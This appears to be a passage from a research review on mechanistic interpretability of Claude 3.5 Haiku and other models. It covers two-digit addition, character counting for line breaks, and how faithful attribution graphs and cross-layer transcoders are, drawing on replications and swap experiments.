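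Models could easily differ in the details of how they add. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained models on addition from scratch and found that when each number is a single token, several strategies work, and the training algorithm can affect which one a model learns.

### Retrieval or computation

Lindsey and colleagues say that Haiku has memorized the addition table for one-digit numbers, as many people have. Nikankin and colleagues also describe each heuristic as memorized. So someone who holds the retrieval view can argue that every step is a stored response to a familiar pattern, and that combining many such responses is still recall rather than arithmetic.

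The best evidence for this side comes from longer numbers. Someone who understands column addition can add numbers of any length, given enough paper. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) reports that a small Llama model could acquire better internal representations of sums and still fail when the numbers had more digits. The paper acknowledges that this failure could also mean the model has trouble representing long numbers. But Haiku's method is itself limited, because it needs an estimate that is off by less than 5, which is easy for a sum near 92 and very hard for a sum in the billions. To add long numbers, a model would have to work digit by digit, as Qwen3 does.

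*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that large models use heuristics instead of a carrying step because their training data never forced them to carry systematically. The paper trained a small model on multiplication in a suitable format, and that model developed an explicit representation of the carry.

However, storing answers is very different from storing the parts used to compute them. Memorizing every two-digit sum would take 10,000 entries. A table of one-digit sums has only 100, or 55 if order doesn't matter, but it can't produce 36 + 59 unless something combines its result with the approximate size of the sum. Beckmann and Queloz apply a similar standard to the modular addition network, which they credit with a principle because it replaced a large collection of separate examples with one circuit. School addition also relies on a memorized table, but people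 don't usually call it retrieval for that reason.

If Haiku had simply memorized that 36 + 59 is 95, we would also not expect one intervention to damage the last digit without affecting the answer's size, or a replacement table entry to move a journal's year from 1995 to 1998.

Reuse is also evidence for this side. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) argues that Llama's addition circuit gives us grounds to trust the model on new cases, because the circuit doesn't depend on whether the question is about months, hours or plain numbers. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models use many of the same neurons for equations, word problems and code. When a model solved a sum in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activations from the success to the failure fixed over 97% of additions and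 subtractions. This shows that the rest of the model can use the activations in either format, but the high figure is less impressive because activations copied from a correct solution of the same sum may already contain the answer.

For two-digit sums, the view that Haiku computes the answer is better supported than the view that it retrieves it. Haiku recalls small facts and combines them by a procedure that works for many pairs of numbers and in quite different texts, which the n-gram version of the retrieval view does not allow for. The method is still limited, and calling it "the addition algorithm" would be misleading. Chollet's version of retrieval hardly differs here from the claim that Haiku computes the sum. He could again say that Haiku has stored a template, this time for estimating the size, looking up the last digit and combining them, but a template that does all this is a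 program for adding two-digit numbers.

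## Counting characters to decide where a line breaks

Haiku keeps track of how many characters the current line contains, although its input never gives this number. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how Haiku uses this count in fixed-width text, where each line has to end before it exceeds a set number of characters. Source code, old emails and court rulings often have this format, so it is common in training data.

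A language model receives only a list of token numbers, which don't directly show how long each token is, so it can't see a line running out of room as a person can. To predict a line break, it has to infer the line width from earlier lines, count the characters in the current line, work out how much room is left and judge whether the next word fits.

Memorized text is little help in predicting line breaks, because the same sentence breaks in different places at different widths. An n-gram model that had memorized a passage at 60 characters a line would break it in the wrong places at 50. The researchers removed the line breaks from ordinary prose and added new ones at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

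### Eight characters left

In the main example, the earlier lines imply a width of 50. The current line has 42 characters and ends in "also called", and the likeliest next word is "aluminum". With the space before it, the word takes up nine characters:

50 − 42 = 8 characters left
42 + 9 = 51, one too many

Haiku therefore predicts a newline with 79% probability. A word like "tin" would fit, bringing the line to only 46 characters.

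In the attribution graph, features for the width of the previous line and the position in the current line activate features for being near the limit. Together with "say aluminum" features, these activate a feature for the next word being too long to fit, which makes a newline more likely and "aluminum" less likely. No other feature in the graph influenced the output more.

So "aluminum" helps cause the newline before it. This resembles the backward planning that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3, where the planned word "accountant" made the model output "an" rather than "a".

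### A curve for the count

Two of the features active on "called" respond to the position in the line. One is active when the line has roughly 35 to 55 characters, and the other at 45 to 65. The researchers found ten features of this kind. Their ranges overlap, so two or three are usually active at once, and their relative strengths narrow down the character count. The ranges get wider as the line gets longer.

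Because each feature fades in as the previous one fades out, the researchers suspected that the features approximated something continuous. For each character count from 1 to 150, they averaged the residual stream over many tokens. The 150 averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix from one angle. Researchers call a curve or surface like this a manifold. Six dimensions capture 95% of the variation among the averages. Rebuilding the curve from the ten features alone gives a close copy with slight kinks.

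A linear probe also predicts the count very well, with an R² of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), but Haiku represents the count along a curve through six dimensions rather than a straight line. On a straight line, 150 counts spaced far enough apart to withstand noise would need very long vectors, which the model's normalization steps shrink. Giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. The curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without either problem.

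Models also represent months and years along curves. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) derives these shapes from how often words appear near each other. That theory doesn't directly explain the curve for character count, since no word in the text stands for the count.

### Adding up token lengths

Haiku builds most of this curve with attention heads in its first two layers. Each token's vector already contains information about the token's length. A counting head attends to the last newline for the first few tokens of a line, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. The share of attention still on the newline therefore indicates roughly how many tokens the line has, which gives a rough character count because tokens average a little over four characters.

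Gurnee and colleagues describe one head that attends to the newline for about four tokens. During that time, it pushes the estimated character count towards 5 to 20. After that, it pushes the estimate towards 40, or about eight tokens of five characters each. It then lowers the estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

The output of each first-layer head lies almost on a straight line, but the outputs of heads that switch at different points add up to a curve. The five main heads in that layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads across both layers reach 0.97. Probes trained at this stage to identify the exact count are still typically off by about five characters, which is far too imprecise to detect that a word is one character too long for the line. The representation becomes more precise in the next layers.

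### Comparing the count with the width

Haiku stores the width of each finished line at the newline that ends it. Attention heads that the researchers call boundary heads compare this width with the number of characters so far in the current line. Like any attention head, a boundary head multiplies the vectors at the two positions by its own matrices and takes the dot product of the results. The larger the dot product, the more the head attends to the newline.

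This wouldn't work if the positions lay on a straight line, like marks on a ruler, because the dot product of two positions would be one number times the other. For a width of 50, it would be 2,100 at a count of 42 and 3,000 at a count of 60, so it would keep rising after the count passed the width.

A circle makes the comparison possible. As a simplified version, suppose that a count i and a width k sit on a circle with period T, like the ones for addition, and that the head rotates the count forward by ε characters. The dot product is then:

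score = cos(2π(k − i − ε) / T)

The score is largest when exactly ε characters are left on the line. If ε is 8, the score is 1 at character 42 of a 50-character line and at character 72 of an 80-character line, so the same head works for any line width.

One circle gives only a coarse signal. If T is 150, the score at character 22 of the 50-character line is still 0.67, although 28 characters are left. A second circle with a T of 50 gives a score of −0.81 there, which brings the average of the two down to about −0.07. The average at character 42 is still 1. These periods are invented, but a curve made of such circles approximates Haiku's well, capturing at most 10% less of the variation than the best possible fit with the same number of dimensions.

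The researchers found the rotation in Haiku's weights. Before a boundary head's matrices act, the directions for a count and for the matching width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 means they point the same way. Afterwards, the highest similarities are close to 1, and they pair each width with a slightly smaller count. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

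A single boundary head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters left on the line. Haiku uses sets of about three boundary heads, each with a different offset, and the sum of their outputs distinguishes counts that are hard to tell apart from one head's output.

### Whether the next word fits

Near the end of the network, Haiku represents the characters left, r, and the length of the next token, n, in directions that are almost at right angles. We can picture them as the two axes of a graph. The model should break the line when:

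n > r

A straight line through the graph separates the two cases, with "aluminum" (r = 8, n = 9) on one side and "tin" (r = 8, n = 4) on the other. If both quantities shared one direction, their contributions would add up, and the model couldn't distinguish a nine-character word with eight characters left from an eight-character word with nine left, even though only the first needs a break.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this rule on real text. Given one place that needed a newline and one that didn't, it ranked them correctly 91% of the time. Some of the errors come from Haiku's wrong guesses about the next word. The researchers don't know how Haiku handles words made of several tokens, or how it determines the line width when earlier lines differ in length.

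### Changing the count

To check that Haiku uses the curve, the researchers changed its position on the curve at the end of the aluminum prompt. They subtracted the average activations for the true count and added those for another count c:

h′ = h − μ(42) + μ(c)

The researchers changed the character count in three neighbouring early layers and shifted the count at the previous word to match. Altering only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. They could also control the newline by altering Haiku's representation of the number of characters left, which takes up just two dimensions.

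Deleting either set of dimensions made Haiku's predictions much worse where a newline came next but had little effect elsewhere, so the researchers probably hadn't just damaged the model overall. They replaced the deleted values with averages from ordinary text, which is a gentler test than setting Texas features to −2 times their normal activation.

Lindsey and colleagues' examples mostly involve things a model could have stored, such as a capital or the last digit of 6 + 9. To decide where a line breaks, Haiku has to measure two quantities in a new text and compare them, which is even harder to describe as retrieval.

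### Two characters that mislead the count

When the researchers looked for other text that the counting heads attend to, they found that heads that normally attend from one newline to the previous one sometimes attend to "@@" instead. Programmers' records of changes to a file use "@@" as a divider, so it might be useful for a model reading them to start counting from there.

They then inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the lines. The heads attended to it as well as to the newline, and Haiku no longer predicted the line break correctly. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried reduced the probability of a newline only moderately. The few that reduced it sharply were mostly code symbols or dividers, such as ">>" and "}}".

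Strings that drew more of the heads' attention tended to affect the newline more, so the effect probably doesn't come only from the symbols making the text look like code, where the line width might not apply. "@@" also misled Haiku when the prompt asked it directly to compare the lengths of two pieces of text. Haiku seemed to measure only from the "@@" onwards, because when the part after the symbol was longer than the alternative, it correctly chose the alternative as shorter. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, since the researchers used their account of the heads to find an error that people would have been unlikely to look for otherwise.

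### The count in open-weight models

A partial reproduction, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), found similar curves in several open-weight models. Gemma-2 models predicted 71% to 78% of line breaks correctly, while the GPT-2 models predicted at most 20%. Size doesn't explain the gap, because the small Pythia-410m reached 64%. T-Tech suspects that training data matters more.

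In these models, the count was easiest to read in later layers than in Haiku, most often between the third and the sixth. This evidence comes from probes and plots without interventions, so it doesn't show that the models use the curve. In the stronger models, the curve goes round once in about 155 characters. Because T-Tech tested only one line width, 150 characters, it is hard to tell whether that period comes from the models or the test.

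### Ten features for one quantity

The attribution graph for the aluminum prompt is accurate within its limits, but its features divide one continuous character count into ten overlapping parts. The line width is also divided among features, so describing a boundary head feature by feature requires a connection for every pair that interacts. When the count and line width are described as curves, the same step is a single rotation. Gurnee and colleagues call the unnecessary complication a "complexity tax".

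The researchers still needed the features to find the curve. They had first tried probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they were probing for a mixture of position and line width that Haiku doesn't represent cleanly. They used the features to identify the right quantities. But dozens of features looked vaguely related to newlines when the researchers read through examples, and the features' roles became clear only in tests on text with known line widths. Such tests are much harder to run for a concept that nobody knows how to measure.

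The number of pieces may also depend on the auxiliary network. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found that sparse autoencoders trained on points around a circle could do slightly better on their training objective by dividing the circle among more features. This doesn't seem to have happened in Haiku, since networks of different sizes learned count features with very similar ranges. There was some splitting by line width, with three features that covered about the same 20 to 45 characters but responded most strongly at different widths.

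Sparse autoencoders represent other continuous concepts less neatly. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied concepts such as years, colours and temperature in Llama 3.1 8B. The autoencoders spread each concept over many partly redundant features, far more than its shape required. For years, some features responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

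This also affects interventions, because the point halfway between two places on a circle lies inside the circle, where no value is represented. Bhalla and colleagues argue that pushing on a single feature likewise moves activations off the curve. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Feucht, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found that steering along a curve produced natural behaviour, while steering in a straight line produced unnatural outputs. Something similar might explain Haiku's odd answer of 98 to 36 + 59 when researchers reversed the feature for a final 6. The reversal may have left activations that no real digit produces.

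One remedy is to regroup the features afterwards. Bhalla and colleagues recovered the groups for colour and temperature by looking at which features tend to be active together or to exclude each other, but they consider this method an unreliable workaround. Researchers at Goodfire instead built a tool that learns small groups of directions from the start. Fel, Kowal and Byun report in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* that most of the concepts the tool found in an image model took up two to four dimensions. They have not yet shown that it works as well on language models.

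## How reliable the graphs are

Dividing one character count into ten features makes a graph harder to read, but the graph can still be accurate. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic, treats this as a problem of simplicity and worries more about mechanistic faithfulness. An unfaithful transcoder produces the same outputs as the model by a different method, so a graph built from it could be easy to read but wrong about how the model works.

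### How much of the model the features capture

The largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has a normalized reconstruction error of 21.7%, so it misses roughly a fifth of the variation in the MLPs' outputs. The largest one for Anthropic's 18-layer research model has an error of about 11.5%, but its replacement model still matched the original's next token only about half the time. The test was hard, because Ameisen and colleagues used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, the result shows how much damage fairly small errors can do as they pass through the layers.

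The local replacement model behind each graph adds the errors back, so its output always matches the original model's. A graph is therefore more reliable when less of it depends on error nodes, which nobody can interpret. Ameisen and colleagues measure this dependence with two scores between 0 and 1.

The replacement score compares the two places where influence on the output can start, the input tokens and the error nodes:

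replacement = influence of tokens / (influence of tokens + influence of error nodes)

In the small Dallas graph used earlier to explain pruning, the "Dallas" token has an influence of 0.85 and the error node 0.15, so the replacement score is 0.85.

The completeness score looks at each node separately. It takes the share of the node's input that doesn't come from errors, then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. In the tiny graph, Texas gets 0.8 of its input from "Dallas" and has a weight of 0.75. The output "Austin" gets nothing directly from errors and has a weight of 1:

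completeness = (0.75 × 0.8 + 1 × 1) / 1.75 ≈ 0.91

The replacement score is stricter than the completeness score, because an error anywhere along a path counts against the whole path. If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from known sources, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is, but replacement falls to 0.64 after two steps and 0.41 after four.

Ameisen and colleagues give both scores for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone":

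| Type of transcoder | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Separate one for each layer | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The two types explain almost the same share of each node's input. The CLT's shorter paths probably account for much of its lead in replacement score.

The simplified diagrams that people read capture less than this. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score theirs because they often leave out necessary but dull features, such as one for "this is a math problem". Birardi and Paulo report scores for a public, hand-labelled diagram of the Dallas prompt in Gemma-2-2B, with 21 features in five groups. Its completeness score is 0.70, but its replacement score is only 0.30, so most of the influence on the answer flows through something outside the diagram.

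A graph like this can show one route to "Austin", but not that the model has no others. This doesn't undermine the experiments in which researchers replaced Texas with California, because they made those changes in Haiku itself and recorded the answers it gave.

### The same outputs by a different method

To test the graphs' faithfulness, Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and measured how much the activations of later features changed. The Spearman rank correlation between these changes and the graphs' influence scores was 0.72, where 1 means the rankings match exactly. This is a good result, although their patching method guarantees some of the direct effects.

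Ameisen and colleagues also made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, then compared the effects in later layers. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. After several layers, they differed substantially, and much more in size than in direction. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the local replacement model's normalization steps are frozen, so it does not rescale unusually large vectors as the original does. The graphs are therefore a reasonable guide to a feature's effects in nearby layers, but a poor guide to the exact size of its effects many layers later.

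Imitating the original model more accurately doesn't seem to fix this. The largest CLTs reproduced the model's activations most accurately but were, if anything, slightly less faithful. In *The Circuits Research Landscape*, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report a similar result for GPT-2. Extra training brought the replacement model's output probabilities closer to the original's, cutting a standard measure of the difference from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705.

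Olah's toy model shows how a transcoder can fit well and still be wrong. He started with a network whose method he knew exactly. It takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values, treating each number x separately:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. A transcoder trained on random inputs learned this method almost perfectly, using two features for each number, one for when it is positive and one for when it is negative.

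Olah then repeated one input in the training data, with a 1 in each of the first three places and zeros everywhere else. When this input made up just 5% of the data, the transcoder learned a feature for it. This happened because the sparsity penalty favors fewer active features, and a dedicated feature can handle this input alone, while the ordinary method needs three.

With invented numbers, the new feature might be:

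f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2)

Suppose the transcoder adds f to each of the first three outputs. For the repeated input, f is 1, which is correct. If all three numbers are 0.9, f is only 0.7, so other features must make up the difference. The original network never adds the three numbers together. The transcoder has memorized an example that the network handles by a general rule.

This error makes a network that computes look like one that has memorized, so it favours the retrieval side of the dispute. A similar error could have produced some of the lookup-table features in Haiku's addition graph. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues warn that transcoders can "shatter" geometric structures, giving addition as their example. Kantamneni and Tegmark found numbers arranged on a helix, while graphs of the same task show a collection of special cases.

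Olah suggests a remedy based on the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. In the original network, each output responds only to its own input. With the memorized feature, each of the first three outputs responds to all three inputs. Training can penalize the difference between the two tables:

L_Jacobian = ‖J(MLP) − J(transcoder)‖²

This removed the memorized feature from the toy model but slightly distorted some of the others. Olah doesn't think a perfect match would be desirable in a real language model, where neurons that each represent several concepts would blur the Jacobian. He presents the whole note as preliminary.

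### Whether a graph could invent the Texas step

A separate transcoder for each layer can misrepresent the model in only limited ways, because it has to reproduce what the model does one layer at a time. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) can misrepresent it in more ways, because a feature in an early layer can write directly to a late one. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* relies on CLTs, and its best-known claim is that Haiku reasons in two steps when it might have needed only one.

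*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this on a network with four inputs, a, b, c and d, each either 1 or −1. The network checks whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. It does so in two layers:

1. Four neurons in the first layer each detect one way in which a pair can differ. For example, ReLU(a − b − 1) is 1 if a is 1 and b is −1, and 0 otherwise.
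2. One neuron in the second layer adds up these four results and subtracts 1. The total is positive only if both pairs differ.

A CLT trained on this network reproduced the outputs of both layers perfectly without using any second-layer features. It learned a first-layer feature for each of the four input combinations that give the answer yes, and these features wrote the answer directly into the second layer. A graph would show one step from the inputs to the answer, although the real second-layer neuron needs the first layer's results.

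The training objective encourages this because it penalizes the CLT for each active feature but adds very little penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. If a feature already has one decoder vector and gains a second of equal length, the combined length that enters the penalty grows by only 41%, and the tanh function further reduces the effect of that increase. Activating another feature in the second layer would increase the penalty much more.

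Real models show signs of the same tendency. A CLT for GPT-2 small often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while transcoders trained for each layer did not have this imbalance. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all of a CLT's contribution to the most likely output came from the first two layers. This evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits of these models.

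The shorter paths in the CLT graph of the prompt about Zagreb and Copenhagen also fit this pattern. They average 2.3 steps, compared with 3.7 in the graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer. The CLT graph merges repeated Copenhagen features, but it also leaves out an interaction that appears in the other graph, where Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature and the two kinds of feature then reinforce each other. If the original model does this, the CLT has removed a real part of the mechanism.

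The Texas result is more credible because the graph shows two steps even though CLTs tend to merge them. This tendency also makes the direct edge from Dallas to "say Austin" weaker evidence of a shortcut, since a CLT might produce that edge even if the model inferred Texas first every time.

A graph could still contain a false chain for another reason. In ordinary text, information about Dallas and Texas tends to occur together. Suppose the original model went straight from Dallas to Austin and represented Texas only as a by-product. A CLT learning to predict when "Austin" comes up could rely on the Texas signal instead of the Dallas one, because both would work about equally well on its training data. The graph would then show Dallas leading to Texas and Texas to Austin, and the second edge would be false.

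The swap experiments would expose this mistake, even if a better fit or a sparser transcoder didn't, because they changed the Texas signal and left the Dallas one alone. Haiku's answer changed with the Texas signal, so the claim that Haiku can use a state to find a capital rests more on the swaps than on the graph, which the researchers used mainly to choose what to swap.

### Why the model attended to the right answer

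Attribution graphs treat attention patterns as fixed, so they sometimes leave out the part of the computation that matters. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku when World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answered B. The graph attributes this answer to information that attention carried from the "B" in the list of options. It doesn't show why attention went to B rather than A or C, so it doesn't explain how Haiku chose the right answer.

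Kamath and colleagues filled much of this gap in July 2025. An attention head decides how strongly to attend from one position to another by computing a score from the vectors at the two positions. If features make up each vector, the score splits into a sum over pairs of features:

score = Σ Σ qᵢᵀ W kⱼ, with the sums running over the features i at the position that is attending and the features j at the position it might attend to

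W is a fixed matrix belonging to the head. When a term in the sum is large, its pair of features makes the head attend there. The full calculation also includes terms for reconstruction errors and for the head's built-in biases.

For the multiple-choice question, the important heads generally tended to attend to "correct answer" features, and did so more strongly when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. Kamath and colleagues checked this by suppressing those features on option B and injecting them on another option. They still couldn't fully explain how Haiku identified 1945 as correct, because error nodes hid the inputs from the question.

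The method's results can also contradict researchers' expectations. Kamath and colleagues expected Haiku to check whether a banana is yellow in two steps, by recalling the colour of bananas and then comparing it with "yellow", but they found no clear evidence of this. Instead, one set of heads attended to "banana" when the colour fitted and another set did so when it didn't. Steering the heads' inputs from yellow towards red changed Haiku's answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seemed to help check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23, again without any clear sign that Haiku had worked out the answer first. Like the "BOMB" case, this is reassuring about the two-step results, because the researchers were willing to report a case where the extra step appeared to be missing.

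In a third example, Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". To prevent this, the researchers had to change the inputs to between 3% and 10% of its attention heads, probably because other heads compensate when one stops attending to the name. They needed to change fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of all other heads. The interventions in the Dallas and addition cases also kept attention frozen, so they may have prevented Haiku from compensating in the same way. Birardi and Paulo didn't freeze attention in their Gemma experiments and could still redirect most answers about state capitals, so the effect on capitals doesn't seem to depend on the freezing.

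The extension has drawbacks. Information can travel between two distant features through a huge number of sequences of heads. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues use sparse autoencoders at every layer, so that each edge crosses only one layer of attention. But they lose the main advantage of transcoders, because the edges through MLPs are no longer linear and may hold only for the exact prompt studied. A head also divides its attention among many positions, and researchers still have to look by hand for features that made the head ignore other positions.

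Others have since worked on this problem. Neuronpedia offers a tool from the OpenMOSS project that includes attention in its graphs. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread applies the method to an attention head involved in rhyme, which attends from the end of "gleam" to the newline after "dream". However, *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, a 2026 conference paper, still says that the field lacks tools for understanding why a model attends to a particular token.

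### Features that are off and nodes that nobody can read

Graphs also leave out inactive features, and sometimes a feature matters because it is off. Haiku has features that make it say it can't answer a question. When somebody asks about Michael Jordan, features for familiar people suppress these "can't answer" features. An ordinary graph of the answer wouldn't show the suppressed features.

Researchers can add inactive features to a graph if they know which ones to look for, but a CLT has millions. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by pairing prompts about known names, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about unknown ones, such as an invented "Michael Batkin". They then focused on features active in at least one prompt of each pair, including those that are off for Jordan but on for Batkin. This works when there is an obvious comparison to make, but it partly gives up an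 advantage of attribution graphs, which is that researchers don't need to guess the mechanism before they start.

In the worst cases there is hardly anything to trace. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku for password-stealing software in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capitalization, and it refused. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had activated the refusal features. The CLT's training data probably contained very little text like this.

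Omissions of this kind make it hard to show that a model did not do something. Researchers found no planned words in about half the poems they studied, and no real calculation behind the cosine value Haiku made up, but the planning or calculation could have been in the error nodes. Positive findings are more reliable, because if changing a known feature changes the answer in the predicted way, that feature matters whatever else the graph leaves out.

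### One prompt in four

Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is helpful to know, since papers often don't mention how many attempts failed. But we can't use this figure to estimate how often Haiku reasons in steps, because they didn't draw their prompts at random from what users ask, and a prompt whose graph made no sense could have involved either hidden reasoning or plain recall. Selection matters much less when the claim is only that Haiku sometimes does something, since a successful swap is evidence for that however many other graphs were unreadable.

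Hand labels are a more serious problem, because a wrong label can change what an experiment shows. Ameisen and colleagues found such errors in their labels for addition features, which they could check against every two-digit sum. From text examples alone, they had labeled one feature as representing sums that end in 5, when it represents adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9, a different step in the calculation. They had also confused features for different degrees of precision. They point out that such errors must be more common with features for concepts like refusal, which have no such check.

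Researchers also choose how strongly to intervene on a group of features. In the acronym example, reversing the "say A" group had little effect on the output, but suppressing it five times as strongly did affect it. That group contained one feature, while "say D" contained six. The strength needed therefore depends partly on how many features researchers happened to put in a group.

The published effects also come from the intervention layer that gave the largest result. Someone who can choose the prompt, the labels, the strength and the layer has many chances to find some effect. This is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but a weaker reason to distrust the swaps. Searching through layers and strengths might easily find a setting that stops Haiku from outputting "Austin", but is much less likely to find one that makes it output the right capital for each of five different places.

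The best protection against successes produced by the search itself is to run the same search on a control. In their swaps between states, Birardi and Paulo gave random features a similar search over steering strengths, with three attempts per pair. The random features still hardly ever produced the intended capital, so searching alone evidently doesn't produce many successes.

### The method in other hands

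In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Decode published *The Circuits Research Landscape*, which brings together several attempts to reproduce the method. EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own software for it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that the graphs were generally sensible and reproduced many of the original findings, though they had missing pieces and parts that nobody could interpret. In many cases, error nodes still blocked important circuits. The paper shows that the results don't depend on Anthropic's code or on Claude, although it isn't fully independent because people from Anthropic helped write it.

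Most of the models were small, and the behaviours were correspondingly modest. One of the better examples is the opening "Because the suspect changed the file", which can continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". A Llama model with about a billion parameters had features for the end of a clause and for the subject of a sentence, and changing those features changed how the model continued the sentence.

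Another example was harder to interpret. To find a rhyme for "bent", models seemed to combine features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es" with features for the actual rhyme. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues can't tell whether the models really do rhyme by combining rough clues or the transcoder has broken a single rhyme feature into odd pieces.

The method is easier to judge when researchers already know roughly what it should find. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", for which GPT-2 small should choose a number above 11. Earlier work found neurons that make years before the starting date less likely and later years more likely. Goodfire trained a CLT whose replacement model matched GPT-2's next token 59% of the time, then examined the features that most affected the answer.

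Many were relevant and easy to interpret, but together they looked different from the known mechanism:

- Some promoted large numbers almost regardless of the starting year.
- One had an effect only for starting years from 6 to 14, and promoted numbers from about 10 to 30.
- One had an effect only when the starting year was 11.
- One of the more influential features promoted small numbers, which is wrong for this task.

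The real neurons apply a fairly general rule, but the CLT's version looks more like a table of special cases, as Olah's toy model would predict. Goodfire chose its features by hand from a single prompt and suggests that combining many prompts might give a cleaner picture. Even so, lookup-table features in a graph are not strong evidence that the model itself uses a lookup table.

Arora and colleagues avoided the problem by not using a transcoder. Their Dallas circuit in Llama 3.1 8B consists of the model's own neurons, so it has no reconstruction error and no auxiliary network that could have introduced a false Texas step. An automatic search found 257 neurons, and the researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions, only two of which made up the "Texas" group. On most of 50 questions about state capitals, changing a single neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital.

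This is probably the best independent support for the Dallas result, because it finds the same steps using a different model and different units. However, Arora and colleagues also froze attention patterns when they traced the circuit, picked the 23 neurons by hand and chose the steering strength for each group. They already knew which six groups Lindsey and colleagues had found, and this may have affected which neurons seemed meaningful to them.

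Transcoder features may also have more in common with neurons than people assumed. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) finds, according to its subtitle, that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If so, training a transcoder changes the graph less than critics fear, at least for those features, but it may also be less necessary.

### Which features steer the answer

Automatic labelling addresses the worry that people see a Texas step because they expect one. Software found the intermediate state or country in 97 of the 100 graphs described earlier. Birardi and Paulo grouped the features using fixed rules instead of a language model's judgment. The rules were based on where each feature was most active across a few related prompts, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin".

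They then compared their groups with the hand-labelled ones for Dallas. Starting from a city in each of the other 49 states, they tried to make Gemma answer "Austin":

| Features strengthened to produce "Austin" | Successful swaps |
|---|---|
| Groups made by the rules | 40 of 49 |
| Groups made by people | 38 of 49 |
| The most influential features in the graph | 6 of 49 |
| Random features | 0 of 49 |

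The rules did about as well as people, so the people who grouped features by hand weren't just seeing what they hoped to see. But the rules used far more features. Their Dallas graph has 458 features in eight groups, compared with 21 in the hand-labelled version.

The third row is more surprising because its features rarely produced the right capital, even though they had more total influence than the labelled ones, sometimes almost three times as much. Ameisen and colleagues had found that influence predicts what happens when a feature is removed, so one might expect it to predict steering as well. A likely explanation is that many influential features do the same job in every question of this type, such as recognizing that it asks for a capital. Removing one would harm the answer, but strengthening it wouldn't favour Austin over Sacramento. Researchers can use influence to identify which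 features matter, but they need to know what a feature represents to predict which answer it will produce.

The success rate also depends heavily on the subject. Birardi and Paulo developed their rules on state capitals and then applied them unchanged to three other kinds of two-step question:

| Question | Successful swaps | Successful swaps with random features |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of the state containing a city | 72.8% | 0.7% |
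| The author of the book in which a character appears | 77.8% | 0.0% |
| The founder of the company that makes a product | 41.7% | 7.6% |
| The first name of the artist who made a painting | 18.9% | 1.1% |

Even for capitals, the swaps hardly ever worked when the target was Nevada, Maine, New Hampshire, Vermont or Alaska. Birardi and Paulo think this is because Gemma rarely gives those capitals as its top answer even without a swap. The low score for paintings might have a similar cause, or the rules might group those features badly. A failed swap could mean that the model doesn't use the intermediate step, that it doesn't know the answer well, or that the method picked the wrong features.

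## Whether the evidence answers the small-model objection

Someone who raises the small-model objection today could mean any of three things:

- Large models trained on general text have no algorithms like those found in small, specially trained networks.
- Large models have them but seldom use them.
- What researchers have found in large models is still retrieval, only of smaller pieces.

One good case is enough to show that large models have such algorithms, but not how often they use them. No number of cases will settle whether to call the result retrieval unless people agree on what retrieval would rule out.

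### Haiku and larger models

At least one large general-purpose model, Haiku, has such algorithms. It learned from general text and served ordinary users, and its answers changed as predicted when researchers replaced a state or an entry in its addition table.

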